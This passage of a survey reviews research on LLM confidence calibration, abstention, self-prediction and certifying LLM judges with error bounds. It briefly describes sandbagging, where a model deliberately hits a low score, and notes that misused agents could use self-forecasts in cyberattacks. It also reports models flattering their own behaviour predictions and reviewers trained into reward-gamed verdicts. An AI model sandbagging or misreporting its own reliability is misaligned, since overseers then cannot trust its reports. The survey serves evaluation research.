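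This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts a model's choice to abstain better than it predicts correctness. It suggests developers should correct the model's estimates, or apply a stricter cutoff from outside, before trying to teach the model how to decide. But the evidence for rational decisions covers only one set of stakes, gaining or losing a dollar. The model also wrote its probability immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more consistent.

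Better forecasts would also carry risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that could foresee its failures would be more dangerous if misused. Similarly, a model could hide its ability by hitting a particular low score on a test only if it knew which questions it could answer.

### Estimates during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues examined whether a model's forecasts improve once it has started a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported problem in existing code. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers told it that the accuracy of these estimates was what counted.

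The forecasts mostly did not improve as the models worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better, but they were comparable to the others or worse.

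Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. They generalised Kadavath's P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed" at a task with many steps. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch.

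Here confidence fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway through and 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate of 27%. The drop was a poor sign of failure, because confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts, and by slightly more in those that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). A rule that called in a human whenever confidence dropped would have done so in almost every attempt. Gemini 3 Pro's results were more encouraging, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

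Confidence may have moved in opposite directions in the two studies because the forecasters differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and prompted it to consider whether the worker seemed confused. The models and tasks also differed, so it is not yet clear which differences mattered.

### Reviewing a finished patch

Once the patch is complete, the forecaster does the job of an LLM judge, estimating how likely a proposed solution to a task is to be correct. Kaddour and colleagues tried an ordinary review and one in which the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a probability. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the study gives them.

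| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast, bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
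| AUROC, bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the AUROCs are much less certain. With only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes, all but one of the reported intervals extend to 0.50 or below. For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than an ordinary review of the result. Those differences could easily be noise, but one would hope for a clear improvement from review, since the reviewer has the patch as well as all the information the forecaster had.

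Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the model started, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy-looking patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Hints with faulty reasoning had a similar effect on Kadavath's P(IK) predictor.

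Searching for bugs lowered the forecasts of all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was almost the same on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the search provided no new information about which patches worked. Adjusting the ordinary forecasts against labelled examples would have given better calibration without the cost of the search. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Both models appeared to get better at telling good patches from bad, but neither gain was statistically significant. The search roughly doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52. Even with the search, the Brier scores were between 0.26 and 0.51, worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%.

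Checking whether several models agree does not reliably catch such errors. Kaddour and colleagues counted any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Before the work, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. Each model was predicting its own success and nearly always expected to succeed, so the agreement mainly reflected shared optimism. After the bug search, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. The share of tasks with a mistaken consensus therefore fell from about 76% to about 27%, though part of this drop may come from seeing the patch, since the first forecasts were made before the work. Shared errors are also a problem for escalation, because a second judge may repeat the first one's mistake.

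Favouritism does not explain the overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about their own patches and each other's.

### Confidence changes less than difficulty

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study failed most of the tasks, and overconfidence tends to be worst on difficult tasks. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension,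 where they did well, nearly all were underconfident.

These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and current age and predicts their age at death. It then states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables provide the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points, but average confidence rose by only 46.

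A model can be overconfident on hard items without being overconfident on average. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of the items in the easy half of a test and 30% of those in the hard half. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart and predicts a 60% chance of success on every item, it is calibrated overall but 30 points overconfident on the hard items and 30 points underconfident on the easy ones. If it can partly tell them apart, both gaps shrink but do not close.

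A judge's stated confidence can therefore correspond to different error rates at different levels of difficulty, so an abstention cutoff that is safe on ordinary items will let through too many mistakes on harder ones. One of the six question sets directly resembled judging, because the models rated answers supplied to them. On average, they gave these answers a higher chance of being correct than the 52% that actually were, so their errors leaned towards accepting bad answers.

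Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the others, and the hard-easy effect was much weaker. This may not carry over to judging. A model can calculate the answer to a LifeEval question from published life tables, which it may have seen in training, but no such table gives the chance that a particular patch works. Reasoning did not help with forecasts of that kind in the experiments by Barkan and colleagues.

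### Stating the price of a mistake

Under the abstention rule, increasing the penalty L for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the confidence a model needs before answering from 50% to 99%. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether models respond to changes in the penalty. They gave 11 models questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that the penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100, that they could abstain, and that they should maximise their expected score.

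The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on how often they abstained. A model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.6 per question at a penalty of 25, and −9.1 at a penalty of 100. It could score zero by declining every question, and it could work this out from knowing that about a tenth of its answers were wrong, even without knowing which ones.

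This seems to conflict with the rational decisions models made about contracts. Overconfidence can explain part of the difference, since a model that is 99.5% confident is right to answer even at a penalty of 100. But the abstention rate stayed the same across very different penalties, which suggests that the models were not using the penalty at all. Barkan and colleagues had their models write down a probability before choosing, and never varied the stakes. Asking for the probability first and applying the cutoff in software would avoid relying on the model for this calculation, but would not correct errors in its confidence.

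Mohamadi and colleagues tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and others of its generation. Some current models decline much more readily, at least on questions of fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In December 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, which nearly always declined or answered only partially when they did not answer correctly.

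Other leading models have guessed far more often, although the rate can change greatly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly.

The model with the lowest hallucination rate is not necessarily the most useful, because the rate doesn't measure how many correct answers a model withheld, and a model with very little knowledge can achieve a low rate by refusing often. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had one of the lowest rates at 8%. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% incorrectly,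 which is over half of the 21% it did not get right. It led because it had more knowledge, and its lead over more cautious models would shrink under a heavier penalty. Progress has still been fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test first appeared.

A model can probably tell that it doesn't know a fact more easily than it can tell that its reasoning is wrong. It may have a fairly direct signal that it doesn't remember a name or a date, but a mistaken proof or program can look sound at every step. So the low rates on AA-Omniscience are good evidence that models can decline, but much weaker evidence that a judge would decline when it can't follow an argument.

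### When the right response is to stop

Some questions have no good answer for any model. For example, a user might ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 such questions in *AbstentionBench*, including some with false premises and some whose answers nobody knows. They tested 20 models, the strongest of which are now well out of date. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should.

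Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the same models without it. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, where the training had raised their accuracy. Their written reasoning often included expressions of doubt or notes that something was missing, but they still gave a definite answer. A better system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals.

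A judge that takes or approves actions faces a harder version of this problem, because it may discover the reason to stop only after it has begun. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for agents with access to simulated tools. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed with the second, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent gets credit only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random cannot exceed 25%.

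The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at declining them. If anything, a model that completed the normal version of a task was slightly less likely to decline the altered one. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at declining as they got better at completing tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at declining (79.0%) than at completing (76.5%).

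Models did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). This is discouraging for LLM judges, which often have to weigh conflicting evidence. Abstention differed little between tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and tasks that would only produce a report. When the warning appeared partway through a task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received it. In one recurring mistake, the agent canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

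Both tests concern flaws in the question or task more than limits on the model's ability. A judge could recognise every missing detail in AgentAbstain and still not know that a complete, well-posed proof is beyond its ability.

### Training with penalties

If instructions have so little effect, developers can build the penalty into training instead. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers does not penalise guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths, each with a different penalty for mistakes. The table shows each copy's results per 100 problems, and the scores it would get if each mistake lost 1 point or 10.

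| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and only one correct answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but also about 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only when mistakes do serious harm. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles learned to separate easy problems from hard ones more sharply. With moderate penalties, it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time.

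Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with penalties from 0 to 10 and stated the current penalty in each prompt, but the model adjusted only slightly to the stated penalty. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. For now, a developer who wants both a cautious judge and a bold one would do better to train two separate models.

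Penalties can also go too far. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that declined everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain when to expect this. The training method they study samples several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model is right with probability p, the abstention rule, rearranged, gives declining the advantage whenever

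L > p / (1 − p)

For a single problem, that leads to the right choice. But training on many problems at once can push the model towards saying "I don't know" to all of them, including ones it could have solved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school maths with a small model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold penalty at about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to almost every problem. In a run with a penalty of about 3, slightly over the threshold, it kept answering.

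Runs above the threshold can avoid ending in constant abstention because p can change during training. If the model becomes more accurate before it stops attempting problems, answering becomes worthwhile again. This may have happened in one of Mohamadi's runs on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, where the model at one stage declined 97% of the easy problems but later went back to answering most of them. This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov used the equivalent schedule successfully on a logic task, though only with small models.

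They also trained two models to review programs, which is closer to judging. A reviewer could call a program correct, a verdict the reward did not check, or call it buggy and supply an input that exposed the bug. When the reward for bug reports was too low, the reviewers drifted towards calling everything correct. When it was too high, they called about half of the correct programs buggy, up from 20–26% before this training. A designer who rewards a judge for abstaining or raising objections therefore has to watch for it doing so too rarely or too often.

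In the logic task, the reward led models to stop reporting the truth, but their activations still distinguished the two kinds of problem. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations before training and applied it unchanged to ten copies that had collapsed into giving the safe, unchecked answer. The probe still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. A judge's failure to report a distinction therefore does not prove that its activations lack it.

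## Comparing predictions about oneself with predictions about others

A model that predicts its own failures may have information about itself, or may only have learned which questions are hard for models in general. Researchers separate the two with a crossed test, in which models A and B both predict which questions A will answer correctly. B can read the questions but not A's memory. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should beat another model given the same outside information. The models must also swap roles and predict B's results, in case one is the better predictor overall.

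### Swapping the predictor

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but learned from different text. They first trained each model on its own trivia results to predict P(IK), its chance of answering correctly. On the 650 test questions that only A got right, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model's average prediction was slightly higher on the questions that only it got right, but still below 50%.

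This comparison is flawed because each model had been trained on its own results and could have learned its strengths from them, as any other model might. The researchers therefore trained both models on A's results and, separately, both on B's. When predicting A, both had an AUROC of 0.863. When predicting B, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846.

It would be hasty to conclude that B knows itself and A does not. B may be slightly better at predicting trivia results in general, which would hide A's advantage in the first comparison and exaggerate B's in the second. Averaging the two differences cancels any such general lead:

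self-advantage = ½ × [(A − B when predicting A) + (B − A when predicting B)]

Here that gives ½ × (0.000 + 0.026), or 0.013.

### Hiding the answer

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exchange between two much larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each pairing of predictor and target, they trained the predictor on the target's graded answers to MMLU questions. They concluded that models have little or no private information about their own correctness.

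In one version the predictor could see the target's answer, and Qwen predicted Llama's results far better than Llama did. But Qwen answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5% versus Llama's 78.3%), so it can recognise more of Llama's mistakes. To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues ran a second version in which the predictor saw only the question.

| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
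|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama | Qwen | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen | Llama | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

With the answer hidden, both predictors have almost the same accuracy on each target. AUROC is more informative than accuracy here, because always predicting success would be about 78% accurate on Llama and 84% on Qwen. Applied to AUROC, the formula above gives a self-advantage of 0.0125, almost exactly what Kadavath's numbers give. Two pairs of smaller models in the same study give 0.009 and 0.005. The two studies' data are therefore closer than their conclusions. If there is an advantage, it is around 0.01, which is too small to improve a judge's abstentions noticeably and may be partly noise.

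When the answer is visible, the self-advantage is negative (−0.017). That would fit the suspicion that a model tends to judge its own mistakes correct. Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them on past results. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five, and Gemma 3 4B predicted its own correctness less well than it predicted any other model's.

If self-knowledge contributes so little, a developer need not rely on the judge to predict its own failures. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the pooled records of eight models. The trained model predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). It also predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (0.867 versus 0.835), though it had seen about eight times as many examples.

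### One model's judgement and the consensus

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, extended the comparison to 20 models and six benchmarks. "Individuated metacognition" is their term for a model's ability to assess its own chances on an item, in a way specific to that model and without attempting the item. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, then looked at the questions on which two models replied differently. If models have this ability, the one that replied yes should do better than the one that replied no more often than the reverse.

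Differences in confidence barely tracked differences in success. The average correlation between them (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.037 on SQuAD, a reading test used here without its passages to test general knowledge, and 0.025 on olympiad maths. Even these small effects may not come from self-knowledge. A model that always says no and always fails would produce a positive correlation when compared with any competent model, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared everywhere except on MathBench, a set of competition problems.

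The exception arose because models trained to reason, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often tried to solve it first and then answered according to how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition. It is still a legitimate way for a judge to find out whether it can do a task, but it takes about as much computation as the task itself, and the judge will be falsely confident if its attempt goes wrong without it noticing.

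They then chose a representative model for each benchmark, asked it the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies to predict whether it would succeed. For comparison, they used the average of single replies from all the models, and simple classifiers based on surface features of text, such as its length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives AUROCs.

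| Benchmark and model | Own repeated judgement | Consensus | Classifier: question | Classifier: question and confidence reasoning | Classifier: question and attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
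| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The consensus predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement in six of the seven rows, and nearly tied in the seventh. On LegalBench, Gemini Flash predicted its own success slightly worse than chance, while a classifier that counted words in its reasoning reached 0.79. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, only the classifier given the attempted solution did well.

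Neither comparison is quite even. Averaging many opinions removes noise, so a consensus can beat a model with some private knowledge. The classifiers learned from labelled successes and failures that the models never saw. Their better results show that a model's text contains usable evidence about its chances of success, much of which is missing from its yes-or-no reply. Several of the models in the table are also well behind the best current models.

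More recent models have not done better on a related task. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. When they were given the exact test items, the correlation was 0.24. A model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Frontier models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge over smaller ones.

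The word "you" did make the predictions more flattering. When models had only a description to go on, they predicted that their own rate of behaviours where a high rate is harmful would be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. This casts doubt on any scheme that asks a judge whether it would give in to pressure or approve a bad answer.

One of the nine evaluations measured ability across MMLU subjects. Models had nearly the same strong and weak subjects, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so this evaluation could reveal little self-knowledge even if it existed. The tests of agents following company policies give better evidence that models have little self-knowledge, because self-prediction was still weak even though most of the variation was specific to each model.

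### Signals that appear once there is an answer

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from models that have already produced an answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it try again. The model judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

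A probe predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.89. It used the activations at the line break straight after the answer, before the request to check it. Stated confidence scored 0.74, and the probabilities of the answer's words were no better than chance. The probe also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed (0.61), while the model's outward signals did not. Adding an estimate of P(IK) did not weaken these results, so the signal reflects more than a sense that the question is hard.

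The signal also affects the model's behaviour. Scrambling the model's representation of its answer almost completely removed its ability to detect errors. Restoring the activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability.

These findings do not contradict the crossed tests. Before answering, a model has little information except how the question looks, and models trained on similar text process questions in similar ways. After answering, the model can check the answer against its stored knowledge, much as a person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a compatible result, that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

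The DeepMind experiment leaves open whether the signal is private to the model, because nobody tested whether a second model's activations predicted the errors equally well when it was given the same answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. Earlier researchers had treated models' ability to learn to predict labels derived from their own activations as evidence of introspection, but the paper found that simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted those labels at least as well.

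In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed test on activations, training probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's, both recorded before any answer. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. However, both models were right or both were wrong on 75–80% of questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations predicted its correctness slightly but consistently better for factual questions, but not for maths. Whether a model knows a fact depends on what it happened to memorise, whereas any model that reads a maths problem may be able to detect its difficulty. The reported gains imply AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 for these probes on the disputed factual questions, so the advantage was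 small in practice.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that answer questions about images to predict their own accuracy on tasks such as counting objects or reading charts, before they saw the test questions. The predictions of 26 open models correctly identified which of two kinds of task was harder for the model 52% of the time. Ranking the tasks by the other models' average accuracy gave the right order 94% of the time.

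Kim and Moon then removed the difficulty that all models share, leaving each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.12 with these, which was not clearly different from zero. The probabilities that models assigned to their own answers on only five unmarked questions of each kind had a correlation of 0.26, while other models' probabilities on the same questions did not help (−0.01). When the models stated a confidence after each answer, the correlation was 0.13. For GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.46 for answer probabilities with five questions per kind and −0.03 for stated predictions. Models evidently have some information about their own weaknesses, but it appears when they attempt the task and is mostly missing from their stated predictions and confidence.

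### Items that look easy

A judge that relies on a shared sense of difficulty can flag a long proof or an obscure legal question, but not an item that looks easy and is outside its own competence. For example, if a software library changed a function after the judge's training data ended, a question about that function would still look routine, and the judge would confidently mark the new, correct usage as a mistake.

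Even when questions vary in difficulty, the models' shared view of which ones are hard is less accurate than its overall score suggests. In Moran and Whiting's SQuAD data, this view had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty, but only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed appreciably in both confidence and success. Much of the overall correlation came from questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong.

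Making the judge solve the item first brings in its own knowledge, which helps only when that knowledge is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges using their own answer as a reference caught more errors when that answer was correct but did worse when it was wrong, because they penalised answers that may have been correct. In the software example, the judge would write the outdated function call and then mark down the correct one for differing from it.

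A second judge with newer training data would disagree, so disagreement is a better warning than the first judge's confidence. However, disagreement can reveal only errors that the judges do not share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of another judging model's wrong verdicts on a medical benchmark, about twice the expected rate. Kim and Moon's results suggest that a developer who can read token probabilities could also run the judge on a few items of each new kind and see where its answer probabilities drop. The correlation was only 0.26, so a drop is a reason to test the judge properly on that kind of item, but this check cannot replace labelled examples.

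## Judges that abstain below a tested threshold

Developers need labelled examples because an LLM judge's confidence usually exceeds its accuracy. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model for a number, asking for a verdict ten times and taking the share of the most common one, and reading the probability of the token that names the chosen answer. The table shows four of the models, with ECE in percentage points.

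| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance, and its confidence was off by about 40 points or more on every measure the researchers used. The lowest accuracies are hard to interpret. Llama's 42% is below chance for a choice between two answers, so the scoring probably penalised something besides wrong picks, perhaps verdicts that changed when the answers switched order.

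Combining judges helped in some cases. When Tian and colleagues had one model weigh the verdicts and explanations of the others, the best combination was right on 86% of pairs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6 points. When GPT-4o did the weighing, the ECE was still 44 points.

Newer models can be overconfident too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 legal questions and stated its confidence. When none of the listed answers was correct and the model was free to abstain, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Discarding answers with a stated confidence below 90% greatly reduced the problem, but identifying 90% as a useful threshold required labelled data.

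### How many verdicts it takes

One way to set the threshold is to run the judge on labelled items and pick the lowest value at which few enough of its verdicts are wrong. However, a judge may do well on 20 labelled items by luck and then do worse on the next thousand.

Suppose that, at some threshold, the judge accepts m labelled items (meaning that it gives a verdict on them) and gets w of them wrong. Let R be its true error rate on accepted items, which the developer can't observe. If the items are independent, each verdict is wrong with probability R, so the probability of no mistakes at all is

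(1 − R)^m

A judge with a true error rate of R = 5% has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of making no mistakes on m = 20 accepted verdicts. That chance falls to 5.1% with 58 verdicts and 4.8% with 59. If R is higher than 5%, the chance is lower for any number of verdicts. So a developer who sees no mistakes in 59 accepted verdicts can certify, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is under 5%.

"95% confidence" describes the test rather than the particular judge, and means that a judge with an error rate of 5% or more would pass at most one time in 20.

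Two statisticians, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson, published the general version in 1934. If there are w mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate is the value of R at which the probability of seeing w or fewer mistakes has dropped to a chosen level δ, here 5%:

sum over k from 0 to w of C(m, k) × R^k × (1 − R)^(m − k) = δ

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m verdicts are wrong. The bound is below the true error rate only when the judge makes so few errors in the m verdicts that the probability of making that few or fewer is under δ, so it is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time.

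If the judge gets one of its 59 accepted verdicts wrong, its observed error rate is 1.7%, but the upper bound on its true error rate rises from just under 5% to 7.8%. The table shows how many accepted verdicts a developer needs for 95% confidence.

| Error rate to certify | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

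Items the judge abstains on don't count towards these totals, so a judge with 20% coverage would need about 295 labelled items to produce 59 verdicts.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this kind of bound to judges that choose the better of two responses. They count a verdict as an error if it differs from the choice of most human annotators. The user sets a tolerable error rate α and a failure probability δ, and the method looks for a confidence threshold λ such that

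P(verdict matches the human majority, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set, so up to a fraction δ of users may draw labelled items that produce a threshold that is too low.

The method begins with a new measure of confidence, which Jung and colleagues call simulated annotators. It imitates the common practice in data labeling of collecting several people's opinions on each item and checking whether they agree. The judge uses five past choices by one annotator to predict which response in the new pair that person would prefer. It does this for five annotators, and the method averages the probabilities. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

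On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the benefit remained when Jung and colleagues kept the examples but assigned the preferences at random, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, so little of it came from imitating particular people. Varying the examples in the prompt is probably enough to expose verdicts that the judge gives for weak reasons.

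Jung and colleagues chose the threshold using a calibration set, which had 500 labelled pairs in most of the experiments. They tested thresholds in a fixed order from the strictest, such as 0.999, to the loosest. At each one they computed the upper bound on the error rate, and they kept the last threshold before the bound rose above α.

Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, the method can choose an unsafe one only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If someone instead tested many thresholds and kept whichever looked best, an unsafe one could pass by luck, so each test would have to be stricter to compensate.

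The method's error guarantee holds even if disagreement with humans does not fall steadily as the judge's confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that the method assumes this steady fall, which may not occur, but *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a fixed-sequence test is valid without that assumption. If a judge's most confident verdicts happen to be unreliable, the search stops early and the judge covers fewer items.

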